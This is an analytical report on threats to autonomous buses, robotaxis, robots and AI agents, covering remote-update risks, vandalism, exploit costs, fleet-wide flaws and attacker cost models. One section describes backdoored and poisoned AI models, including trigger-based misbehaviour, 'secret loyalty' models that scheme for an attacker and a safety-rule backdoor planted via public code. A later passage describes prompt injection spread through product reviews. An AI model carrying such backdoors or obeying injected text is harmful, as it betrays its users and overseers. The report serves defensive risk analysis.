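In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could use the buses for surveillance or control them remotely. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter reports the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

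| Question | Yutong | VDL |
|---|---|---|
| Can the maker update the software remotely? | Yes | No |
| Can the maker reach the battery and power controls? | Yes, over a mobile network | Not by remote update |
| Could the maker stop the bus? | "In theory" | Not by remote update |
| Can the cameras send pictures over the internet? | No | No |

Møller reports that Ruter found no evidence that Yutong had misused its access. Ruter also found no hidden kill switch. Yutong could connect to the bus through its ordinary channel for updates and diagnostics, which used a Romanian SIM card. According to Fortune (2025), Yutong told a newspaper that it encrypts data about its buses, stores it in Germany, and uses it only for maintenance and improvements. Encryption would keep outsiders from reading the data, but it wouldn't stop Yutong from sending a harmful update.

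The testers also found flaws in a separate Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The provider has since fixed them, but a third party might have been able to exploit them without help from Yutong or the Chinese government. An owner who worries only about the supplier's loyalty could overlook that danger. A European supplier with a badly secured update service could pose the same danger.

Some later accounts made the finding sound more definite. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes access that would let Yutong disable the buses "remotely at will". Ruter did not demonstrate that. Ruter also says the bus's critical systems have only one connection to the outside world, so it can cut that connection or delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. It is also building firewalls and tightening its requirements for new buses.

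Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz. A state would gain almost nothing by stopping one, but it could gain a great deal by stopping all of them at once during a crisis. Yutong would have much to lose, because it has sold tens of thousands of vehicles around the world and foreign customers would have little reason to trust it again. The Chinese government would bear only part of that loss, and in a war it might care little about bus exports. Sabotage through the supplier is therefore unlikely in peacetime but harder to rule out in a serious conflict. Ruter expects the danger to grow as buses become more automated and their systems more closely connected.

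### Tampering with an AI model unseen

Many autonomous systems will depend on AI models, and a state could change how a model behaves without touching the machines that use it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Owners can usually detect sabotage by testing the model's performance. The simplest form of subversion, a consistent political bias, is also fairly easy to detect by questioning the model repeatedly.

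A backdoor is harder to find because it makes the model misbehave only when it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or an image. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally in tests but refuses to attack anything carrying a certain visual marker. A delivery robot's model could in principle have a similar backdoor that makes it stop when it sees a particular sign. Banerjee and Aarne expect that future models could scheme for the attacker without any trigger, which they call a secret loyalty.

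This kind of attack suits a state because it reduces two of the costs in the formula. The failures look like ordinary mistakes, so exposure is less likely, and the state may be able to use the backdoor more than once before anyone finds it. One backdoor can also reach many targets. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence corrupting an AI coding agent in 2028 to write subtle flaws into American software, and hackers using those flaws to get into banks, military systems and industrial controls.

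The usual way to plant a backdoor is to put malicious text into a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough, in models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). If a filter removed 99.9% of the malicious documents, an attacker would need to publish 250,000 to get 250 through. In their example of a much larger model, those 250,000 would be only about 0.0003% of the training data. However, outsiders can't control which of their documents a developer uses or what the model learns from them. An insider could place the text more precisely but might get caught.

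Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, ahead of insiders and terrorists, and also discuss AI systems with goals of their own. They expect little interest from criminals, who can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen data. A criminal could bias a model that investors use and then bet on the result, but wouldn't know how closely investors would follow the model's advice. Flooding social media with praise for a cryptocurrency would be a much simpler way to mislead trading agents.

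There is little evidence that states are doing this yet. Banerjee and Aarne describe a researcher who gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor around its safety rules by placing text in public code repositories, but he worked alone and announced what he had done. Google reported that it had not observed direct attacks on leading AI models by state-run hacking groups, although companies and researchers often tried to copy its models' abilities. Google's report is some evidence against direct attacks but weaker evidence against backdoors, because a successful backdoor would be hard to observe.

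### Attacking robotaxis in the street

People who attack robotaxis rarely hack their software. In Denver, a man has used his car and traffic cones to trap Waymo cars, then thrown eggs at them. The cones work because Waymo cars treat them as marking a closed area. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police attribute about 30 incidents to him since Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026.

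The attacks cost Waymo roughly $2,000. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives this as a total after mentioning seven attacks in October, while Stumpf describes it as the most Waymo had to pay for cleaning. If it covers all 30 incidents, they averaged about $67 each, and if it covers only the seven, about $286. Both amounts are tiny for Waymo, but the eggs cost the attacker even less.

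He also has little reason to fear punishment. The police have photographs and video of him and know which car he drives, yet the district attorney's office said it didn't believe he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. Officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him. Cameras can raise the chance of getting caught, but they don't deter anyone if no penalty follows. With C and qF both close to zero, even mild satisfaction makes the attack worthwhile.

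Other attacks have been far more serious. Crowds burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. The cars were conspicuous, empty and easy to stop, so the protesters may have burned them without objecting to automation. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood. That month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described an incident in San Francisco in which vandals left a passenger inside a Waymo in grave danger. Attackers who only want to damage a machine can still hurt someone, and a car can't drive its passenger away if it stops for anyone standing in front of it.

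A prank in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's service without damaging anything. Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. The cars backed up, and Waymo stopped offering rides there until the next morning, according to Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*. Hong compares the prank to the floods of traffic that botnets send to websites.

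Walz's group used the app as any customer can, and the cars did what Waymo had built them to do, so this was not a compromise. Stronger passwords or encryption would not have prevented it, although Waymo could limit how many cars it sends to one street. Still, the participants wanted to see a fleet stop, and a prankster with a real exploit might want the same thing. The main practical difference is scale, because Walz needed another person for every car, while someone who had hijacked thousands of customer accounts could have summoned cars all over the city alone.

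### Anger over lost jobs

People who lose work to autonomous vehicles have a reason to resent them. In 2017 MIT Technology Review's *Hackers Are the Real Obstacle for Self-Driving Vehicles* predicted that unemployed truckers and former Uber drivers might dazzle the cars' sensors with laser pointers to make them crash. At the time, there were no reports of hostile hackers attacking self-driving vehicles.

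The man in Denver is the best candidate for such an attacker so far. Police traced his car's registration to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, and Lyft competes with Waymo. But nobody has published his name or his reasons, and someone who rents from such a company could dislike robotaxis for other reasons. There is no well-documented case of a driver hacking a robotaxi because of a lost job.

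Drivers are angry. A union in Atlanta says that Waymo is pushing down the pay of Uber and Lyft drivers (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026). Their response has mostly been political. In July 2026, drivers there held a rally and circulated a petition to regulate Waymo (95.5 WSB, *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta*, 2026).

Lawful pressure has sometimes worked very well. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that labour groups, including a union of more than 70,000 app drivers, got the governor to drop a provision that would have legalised driverless ride services. According to Hong, New York's mayor has refused to renew Waymo's licence, citing the interests of taxi drivers.

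These successes matter because an attack has to be worth more than anything else the attacker could do with the same time. Thirty eggings barely affected Waymo's business in Denver, while the drivers in Massachusetts blocked a law that would have opened the whole state to Waymo and its competitors. If a hacked car injured someone, drivers could also lose the public sympathy that gives them political influence. Sabotage might appeal more to drivers in cities where robotaxis have already arrived and petitions have failed, particularly those who have lost their income and no longer expect politicians to help.

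## What it costs to break into a robot or vehicle

Taking over a robotaxi's software takes skill that simple vandalism does not. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit for it, get within reach of the machine and usually stay unnoticed for a while. The same exploit may work in many attacks, but the attacker has to reach each new target and hide from its owner.

The net-gain formula excludes the attacker's own hours from C. We still need to price skilled time, because many attackers would have to hire an expert or buy a finished exploit.

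### From a flaw to a working attack

Finding a flaw in a robot can be quick. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and another security researcher bought a Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree, with their own money. Within two days of its arrival on 24 October 2025, they had found a flaw that gave them full control of its computer. They worked on it together for seven days. At the $59 an hour that Putman and colleagues assumed for a developer, their labor would cost about $6,600 if both worked eight hours a day, not counting the robot and a $400 controller. They had a head start because hobbyists had already published a way to unlock the robot's software.

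An exploit can stop working before anyone uses it. When Laflamme reported the flaw, Unitree asked him to test the exploit on a newer version of the software, and it failed. The same day, he and his colleague found another way in, but a less skilled attacker who had bought the first exploit would have had no working replacement.

Small mistakes can ruin an exploit too. At a contest in 2025, a team from Compass Security failed to hack an Alpine car entertainment system because the team's code was one byte too long. Bieri (2026) explains in *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026* that the network address at the contest was longer than the one the team had practised with.

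The attacker may also have to be near the machine. In August 2026 Laflamme published two flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid robot, each of which gave an attacker full control. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both attacks work only at close range, because one uses a cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi and the other uses Bluetooth. A thief would have to travel to each robot and risk being seen.

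Attackers don't have to travel to a machine if they can get into whatever controls it. *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (Computer Weekly, 2026) predicts that they will target passwords, cloud services and update channels. Some equipment can be reached directly from the internet, like the controllers that Iranian hackers attacked in American water utilities. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that the number of exposed industrial control devices is still rising despite published flaws and hacking campaigns.

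An intruder needs little effort to stay unnoticed if nobody is monitoring the system. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) at Alias Robotics, the company that created the Akerbeltz ransomware, examined a server that collects data from Hookii robot lawnmowers. They report that an outside computer had been connected to the server for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes. They don't identify the computer's owner, who could have been a legitimate contractor.

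### Prizes and bounties

Contests and bounties put a price on finding a flaw and building an exploit, but not on reaching a real target or avoiding detection. At Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest in Tokyo run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, researchers win money by breaking into car equipment through flaws its makers didn't know about. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the latest prize total. The earlier totals come from *Announcing Pwn2Own Automotive for 2025* (Childs, 2024) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025 Day Three and Final Results* (Zero Day Initiative).

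| Contest | Total paid | New flaws | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,323,750 | 49 | $27,015 |
| 2025 | $886,250 | 49 | $18,087 |
| 2026 | $1,047,000 | 76 | $13,776 |

The average payment has fallen by about half in two years, but that doesn't prove flaws have become easier to find. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) explains that only the first team to break into a target wins the full prize. In 2026, fourteen teams broke into the same Alpine entertainment system. The first won $20,000, while several whose flaw another team had already used got $2,500 each. The mix of targets also changed. One team hacked a Tesla twice in 2024, but the only Tesla award in 2026 was $35,000 for an attack through a USB port.

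The organisers offered far more than they paid. SecurityWeek's *Over $3 Million in Prizes Offered at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* reports that the top prize offered was $500,000 for remotely taking over Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system with the deepest level of access. Childs lists no attempt at that prize, and the largest award paid was $60,000 for hacking a fast charger.

An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that an attack is difficult. A team that gave itself a 5% chance of winning $500,000 would expect to win only $25,000 on average, so it might not start if the research cost $40,000. A team that already had a working exploit might also leave the prize unclaimed, hoping to sell the exploit for more.

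Robot makers pay much less. Laflamme earned $6,700 for his work on the G1, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). Phone exploits earn much more. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* that, at an October contest in Ireland, exploits for that phone alone earned more than half of what the whole car contest had paid in January. Brokers, who resell exploits mainly to governments, offer even more. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone.

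Phone exploits sell for more than robot exploits partly because buyers have more use for them, though phones may also be harder to hack. A government can use a phone exploit to read a minister's messages, but it would gain little from hacking the minister's robotic lawnmower.

### What a price reveals about criminals

Hacking contests reward very different attacks from those car thieves use. Zero Day Initiative's rules for the Tesla category of its contest exclude relay attacks, key cloning and most attacks that need physical access to the car. An attack with the wiring device that thieves used on Ian Tabor's Toyota would win nothing, although sellers advertise such devices for up to €5,000. The contest offered $500,000 for a kind of Autopilot takeover that no criminal is publicly known to have used.

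The asking price of the wiring device is better evidence of criminal demand than any of the prizes, because its sellers want customers who will use it on cars in the street. A bounty shows what a manufacturer will pay to learn about a flaw, which depends on its budget and how much it worries about bad publicity.

A bounty can still raise the price criminals pay for a flaw. A researcher who could get $6,700 legally would want more than that from a gang, to make up for the risk of prison. But this works only if the maker wants to hear about the flaw. Hypershell, which makes powered exoskeletons for walkers, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports", so a researcher who found a flaw in its products would have no bounty to give up by selling to criminals.

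The most a criminal would pay for an exploit depends on how much it could earn. In the earlier example, a way to divert delivery robots by remote command was worth up to $750 per robot to a thief. The thief would have to steal at least nine robots to justify buying the exploit at $6,700, and at least 667 to justify buying it at $500,000.

An exploit with no value at a contest may still be useful to a criminal. Bieri writes that Alpine had not fixed any of the flaws from earlier contests that let an attacker run code on its systems, and that his team's exploit from the previous year still worked. The 2026 rules barred teams from reusing flaws from earlier contests, so the old exploit couldn't win a prize.

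### How exposed robots are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis covers data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results for the 255 robot-specific records.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
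| The group confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| The flaw could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

Between 40 and 128 of the flaws have both the first problem and no confirmed fix. The minimum is 40 because the 167 flaws with the first problem and the 128 without a confirmed fix add up to 40 more than the total. For AI software, the group confirmed fixes for 90% of flaws.

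The percentages describe published flaws, so they don't mean that two-thirds of robots are open to attack. One badly designed robot that many researchers study can add many records, and a robot that nobody has examined adds none. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. VicOne, which helped build the database, also has a commercial interest in showing that robots are vulnerable.

An attack over a network can still require the attacker to be nearby. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, that lets someone watch through its cameras and steer it without logging in. Defeating the software costs almost nothing, but the attacker first has to join the robot's internal Wi-Fi, which may mean getting close to a guarded military site. Spain's cybersecurity agency says there is no fix yet.

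In 2017, the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank and Universal Robots and found similar weaknesses, nearly 50 flaws in all. Some robots accepted commands over a network without a password, sent data unencrypted or installed software updates without checking who had made them. IOActive contacted six makers, and four replied. Two promised fixes that they never delivered, and one flaw took more than a year to fix.

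IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) argues that little has changed, because three consumer robots examined for the Alias Robotics study lacked the basic protections that IOActive had recommended nine years earlier. It also claims that AI has removed attackers' need for expertise. But the researchers behind the 2017 results found nearly 50 flaws without modern AI, which suggests that the need for expertise was already a small obstacle. Robots are probably easy to hack mainly because their makers leave out basic security.

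The review's author also co-wrote the Alias Robotics study, so the review doesn't independently confirm it. Laflamme is another of the study's co-authors. Much of the recent evidence on robot hacking therefore comes from a small group of specialists, who may choose robots they expect to be insecure.

### How much faster AI makes the work

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an AI hacking tool called CAI on a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell exoskeleton and a Hobot window-cleaning robot, giving it only the name of each product. The tool looked for ways to connect to each robot, tested them for weaknesses and built exploits. People guided it and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud systems.

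The researchers report nine flaws in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner, and they rated 30 of the 38 high or critical in severity. An attacker could take full control of the lawnmower's computer without a password, and one set of login details worked for every machine of its kind. The exoskeleton accepted commands for its motors from any Bluetooth device in range. An attacker near the window cleaner might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass.

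The tool took about seven hours in total. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, and say AI made the assessments three to five times faster.

This estimate is shaky. The researchers did not have experts repeat the work under the same conditions, and they write that the reported times "do not represent controlled measurements". Alias Robotics makes CAI, so a large speed-up is good for its business. The paper's summary also claims that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but 33 hours is less than one working week.

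The paper's best check on the claimed speed-up comes from an outside team that examined the exoskeleton without relying on the AI tool to lead the work and got similar results in about five hours. According to the paper, three copies of the tool working at once could finish all three robots in roughly three hours, so no single robot can have taken the tool much longer than that. If the exoskeleton took three hours, AI was 1.7 times as fast as the outside team, and if it took one hour, five times as fast. The claimed speed-up is therefore possible for this robot, but the actual one could be much smaller.

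At $59 an hour, cutting expert work from 33 hours to seven would reduce its cost from $1,947 to $413. Even this full saving would come to only about $510 per robot, before the cost of running the tool. A thief would still have to pay for a van and a helper.

AI could matter more if it let untrained people do an expert's job. The paper claims that anyone with access to the best AI tools can now hack robots this way, but specialists operated the tool in the study, and they knew when to redirect it and which findings to believe. A fair test would give beginners the same robots, with and without AI, and compare how many working exploits they produced.

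A few of the 38 findings are also uncertain. The researchers did not build working exploits for two of the exoskeleton flaws, and one problem in the window cleaner's cloud service appeared only once. An attacker who needs only one flaw still has up to 35 to choose from across the three products.

### What has changed for attackers

There is better evidence that AI has made ordinary computer attacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

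The statement is consistent with the FBI's December warning about automated attacks. Neither is specifically about robots, but cheaper attacks on office computers also make it cheaper to stop the machines that depend on them. AI, competition between sellers, or both may have helped lower the price of access to company networks.

AI may have reduced the cost of building exploits even more than the cost of finding flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems built working exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. That would make the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix more dangerous, because they are already public. But an attacker usually needs a robot to test the exploit on, which can cost thousands of dollars. Exploits for ordinary software are much cheaper to test because the software can run on a rented computer.

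AI does less to help an attacker reach a robot that responds only to nearby devices. An attacker using Bluetooth to break into a G1, for example, still has to get a device within range. For remote attacks, AI could help find machines that are exposed online or write a convincing email to an employee with access to the control service.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same tools, and a maker has its own source code, doesn't have to hide and can test a robot before selling any. If CAI can examine three robots in seven hours, makers could run it on every new model. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in old code without hints, and then more than a hundred previously unknown ones in part of Linux. The Hookii lawnmower and many other robots use this operating system, and the volunteers and companies that maintain it are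 now fixing the new bugs.

But finding flaws faster helps only if somebody fixes them. Unitree released an update for the second Go2 flaw on 24 February 2026, almost four months after Laflamme first contacted the company. He expects the other flaw to remain in the education and research version because of how its customers need to use the robot.

Unitree dealt with the G1 flaws more quickly. It fixed its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, and owners didn't have to do anything. On 1 September it released an update for the robots themselves, which owners had to install. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) noted in August that nobody had verified a fixed version, and Laflamme has not tested the September update.

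Suppose AI helps an attacker and a robot maker find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker has a working exploit after three days, and the maker takes 118 days to update its robots, roughly as long as Unitree took with the Go2. The attacker can use the exploit for 115 days. If better AI helped both sides find the flaw a month earlier, the attacker would still have 115 days. But if the maker could deliver the update in 30 days, the attacker would have only 27. A thief who diverted one delivery robot a week would then get three instead of 16, too few to justify paying $6,700 for the exploit.

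## How fleet size changes the attacker's reward

A thief who steals delivery robots with a van has to pay for the van and a helper every time, but an attacker who breaks into the service that directs the robots pays for one break-in and can then send commands to all of them. A fleet is many machines or agents of one kind that share software, keys or a control service, as these robots do. A shared component is anything the whole fleet depends on.

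Suppose breaking into the control service costs $100,000 and each robot is worth $500 to the attacker. With 50 robots, the attacker loses $75,000. With 5,000, the attacker gains $2.4 million from the same work, because the cost per robot falls from $2,000 to $20.

### Flaws that reached whole fleets

In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four Unitree models, two robot dogs and two humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the robots protected their Bluetooth setup channel with the same keys, which Makris had already posted online. Anyone in range could log in with those keys and hide a command in the name or password of a Wi-Fi network, and the robot would run it with full privileges. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a Spanish government record of the flaw,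 it affected several product lines because all Unitree models use software derived from the same code.

The code the researchers released only rebooted a robot. They said that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and take them over, building a botnet without human help, but they inferred this from how the flaw worked and did not publish a demonstration.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that Unitree's G1 humanoids shared a key that encrypted their configuration files, and wrote that "compromising one device exposes the entire fleet". They had shown this only for the outer layer of encryption, since they had only partly broken the inner layer. Reading a robot's configuration files also falls far short of controlling it.

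By the time Olivier Laflamme attacked Unitree's G1 robot in 2026, an intruder needed a different key for each robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Unitree's cloud service, now the component the robots shared, gave that key to anyone with a free account without checking whether they owned the robot. A compromised G1 could then attack others within Bluetooth range, so an attacker might have to visit a warehouse only once. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, which shows that the attack can spread but not how far.

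Unitree's cloud fix in July stopped the attack in the form he had demonstrated. The Hacker News reports that an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw is not on the list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is only weak evidence that nobody used it, because few robot owners monitor their machines for intruders.

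A flaw that works over the internet is more valuable because the attacker doesn't have to go near any robot. In their talk *Skynet Starter Kit* at a German hacker conference in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described using a flaw in Unitree's cloud management to take over any G1 robot connected to the internet.

Shark's robot vacuums had a similar weakness. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reports that a certificate (a digital credential) stolen from one vacuum let an attacker run commands on others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The flaw exposed live camera feeds, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords. A researcher reported it in March 2026, and Shark had not fixed it by mid-July. Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, estimates that millions of vacuums were vulnerable, but one certificate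 would reach only those in its own region. Every Yarbo robot lawnmower sold had the same password, which gave access to the cameras and controls of several thousand of them from anywhere on the internet, according to Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026).

The Eiliko, a toy companion made by Energize Lab, is worth little to a thief, but its users tell it private things. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The company also kept profiles of users' ages, jobs and relationships, which a scammer could use to choose victims. As a test, Azdoufal altered the memory of a Verge reporter's robot, which then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car crash. Azdoufal said an attacker could change all 68,000 robots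 at once, but the published test involved only one.

There is no well-documented case of criminals using any of these flaws, and Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small. But criminals have used shared weaknesses in simpler devices on a huge scale. Mirai exploited factory passwords, and BadBox 2.0 used preinstalled malware.

AI agents can share a weakness even if different companies run them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on the same base model can all fail at the same time on the same input. An attacker who found a prompt injection that worked on one shopping agent could put it in a popular product review and wait for thousands of similar agents to read it.

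### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies employ staff at remote-assistance centres to help cars with situations they can't handle. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of these staff work in the Philippines, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). He said that they guide the cars but do not drive them, and that nobody can hack into a car and drive it remotely. Senator Edward Markey said the arrangement had "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

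An attacker inside Waymo's remote-assistance centre who couldn't steer a car might still give it bad advice or prevent the staff from answering. Either attack would affect only the cars that asked for help. Suppose 2% of the cars still running in Waymo's fleet of roughly 4,000 need help each hour, and each waits where it is until help arrives. If the staff couldn't answer, about 80 cars would be stranded after one hour and about 310 after four. That could block a lot of streets, but an attacker who could send a stop command to the whole fleet would strand all 4,000 at once.

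Bad advice from an assistance centre could be more dangerous than no advice. The danger depends on whether a car rejects advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect. Peña said the car is always in charge of the driving, which suggests it can reject such advice, but he was speaking for the company and offered no test results. An attacker might also get in through a bribed or careless worker, and the damage would then depend on whether that worker's login gave access to a few cars or to the whole fleet. There is no well-documented attack on a robotaxi assistance centre.

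### When the fleet becomes the better target

In their preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, calculate how large a fleet must be before an attacker should attack its shared component rather than a single target. The paper is mainly about financial companies whose AI agents run on the same model, but its reasoning can also be applied to robots and cars.

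The attacker has two choices. Attacking the shared component harms all K machines by M dollars each. It costs c_c and carries an expected penalty of P_c. Attacking a single target does v dollars of harm and costs c_i, and the model treats the penalty for it as negligible. L is the weight that the attacker gives to harm, so an attacker with L = 1 values a dollar of harm at one dollar. The two choices are worth:

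**shared component = LMK − c_c − P_c**

**single target = Lv − c_i**

The shared component is the better target when the first amount is larger than the second. Moving the costs to one side and dividing by LM gives the fleet size at which this happens:

**K\* = (c_c + P_c − c_i + Lv) / (LM)**

The table works this out for two attackers, using illustrative values.

| | Profit-seeker | State |
|---|---|---|
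| Cost of attacking the shared component (c_c) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expected penalty for doing so (P_c) | $5 million | $0 |
| Cost of attacking a single target (c_i) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm to a single target (v) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Harm per machine in a fleet-wide attack (M) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight given to harm (L) | 1 | 10 |
| **Fleet size above which the shared component is the better target (K\*)** | **about 4,018** | **about 170** |

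An attack on a single machine does much more harm to it than a fleet-wide attack does to each machine. An attacker who concentrates on one car might steal or wreck it, while a command to the whole fleet might only keep each car off the road for a few days.

The state's threshold is lower because it fears no penalty and gives harm ten times the weight that the profit-seeker does. With only the first difference, its threshold would be about 1,518 machines. With only the second, it would face the full $5 million penalty, and its threshold would be about 420. As L grows, the costs matter less, and the threshold approaches v/M, which is 20 machines here.

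Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 cars is close to the profit-seeker's threshold, and its planned fleet of 20,000 would be nearly five times the threshold. The threshold is based on invented values, so the comparison doesn't measure Waymo's actual risk. But it shows that a company could become a more attractive target by growing, even if its security stayed the same.

Defenders can raise the threshold by making the shared component harder to attack or by making punishment more likely. Each extra $1 million of cost or expected penalty raises the profit-seeker's threshold by 500 machines. An extra $1 million of cost raises the state's threshold by only 50 machines, and the threat of punishment may not raise it at all.

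The model assumes that both attacks succeed. If the attack on the shared component worked only half the time, the profit-seeker's threshold would double to 8,035 machines. The model also compares a single attack of each kind, but a criminal may be able to rob single machines repeatedly. Fifty robberies at a profit of $35,000 each would make $1.75 million, and the fleet would then need more than 4,875 machines to be the better target.

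Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker who can decide how hard to try. The attacker chooses p, the chance that a fleet-wide attack succeeds, and each increase in p costs more than the last. In their model, the attacker maximises

LMKp − (κ/2)p²

where κ sets how quickly the cost rises. The best choice is p = LMK/κ, up to a maximum of 1. If κ is $20 million, the profit-seeker aims for a 10% chance of success against 1,000 machines and a 20% chance against 2,000. The expected harm rises from $200,000 to $800,000. Doubling the fleet therefore quadruples the expected harm, and each machine's share of it doubles from $200 to $400.

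### Where the reward stops growing

The threshold depends on the attacker's reward growing in proportion to fleet size. But Nagaraj and Lee describe what a profit-seeker can extract as "bounded and concave in harm", meaning that it grows more slowly than the harm and eventually levels off. Their threshold formula doesn't account for this.

Ransom is an example, because a gang can't collect more than the victim can pay. Suppose the fleet operator can pay at most $6 million. The next table shows the profit-seeker's gain from attacking the shared component, after subtracting the $8 million in costs and expected penalties.

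| Machines in the fleet | Harm to the fleet | Net gain with no limit | Net gain with a $6 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2 million | −$6 million | −$6 million |
| 3,000 | $6 million | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| 5,000 | $10 million | $2 million | −$2 million |
| 20,000 | $40 million | $32 million | −$2 million |

With the limit on what the operator can pay, a profit-seeking attacker loses at least $2 million by attacking a fleet of any size and would do better to attack a single target. There is no threshold fleet size unless the operator can pay more than about $8 million or the attack gets cheaper. If the expected penalty fell from $5 million to $2 million, the threshold would be about 2,518 machines.

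Thieves face an even lower limit, because they have to physically collect what they steal. A thief who could redirect 4,000 delivery robots might have room for 30 in a garage and little time before the police arrived. At $3,000 in parts per robot, those 30 would bring in $90,000, and compromising the other 3,970 would add nothing. Botnet operators are less limited, since a hijacked device earns money where it is, though offering enough new proxies could lower the price of each.

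A saboteur's reward may grow faster than the fleet. A city with spare buses can cope when a few break down, but if an attacker stops every bus, people can't get to work and other transport fills up. M is then higher in a large attack than in a small one. The linear formula would overestimate the appeal of stopping a few machines and underestimate the appeal of stopping them all.

A small amount per machine can also add up if the shared component is cheap to break. Paganini reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. At 40 hours a week and the $59 an hour used earlier for a developer's time, that comes to roughly $31,000, about a hundredth of the $3 million in the example. Suppose a similar effort gave a data thief access to a fleet of household robots worth $2 each to the thief, who expected a penalty of $50,000. The thief would break even at about 40,500 robots. After costs,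 the thief would earn $55,000 from a fleet the size of Eiliko's and $1.9 million from a fleet of a million.

### Losses that insurers may not cover

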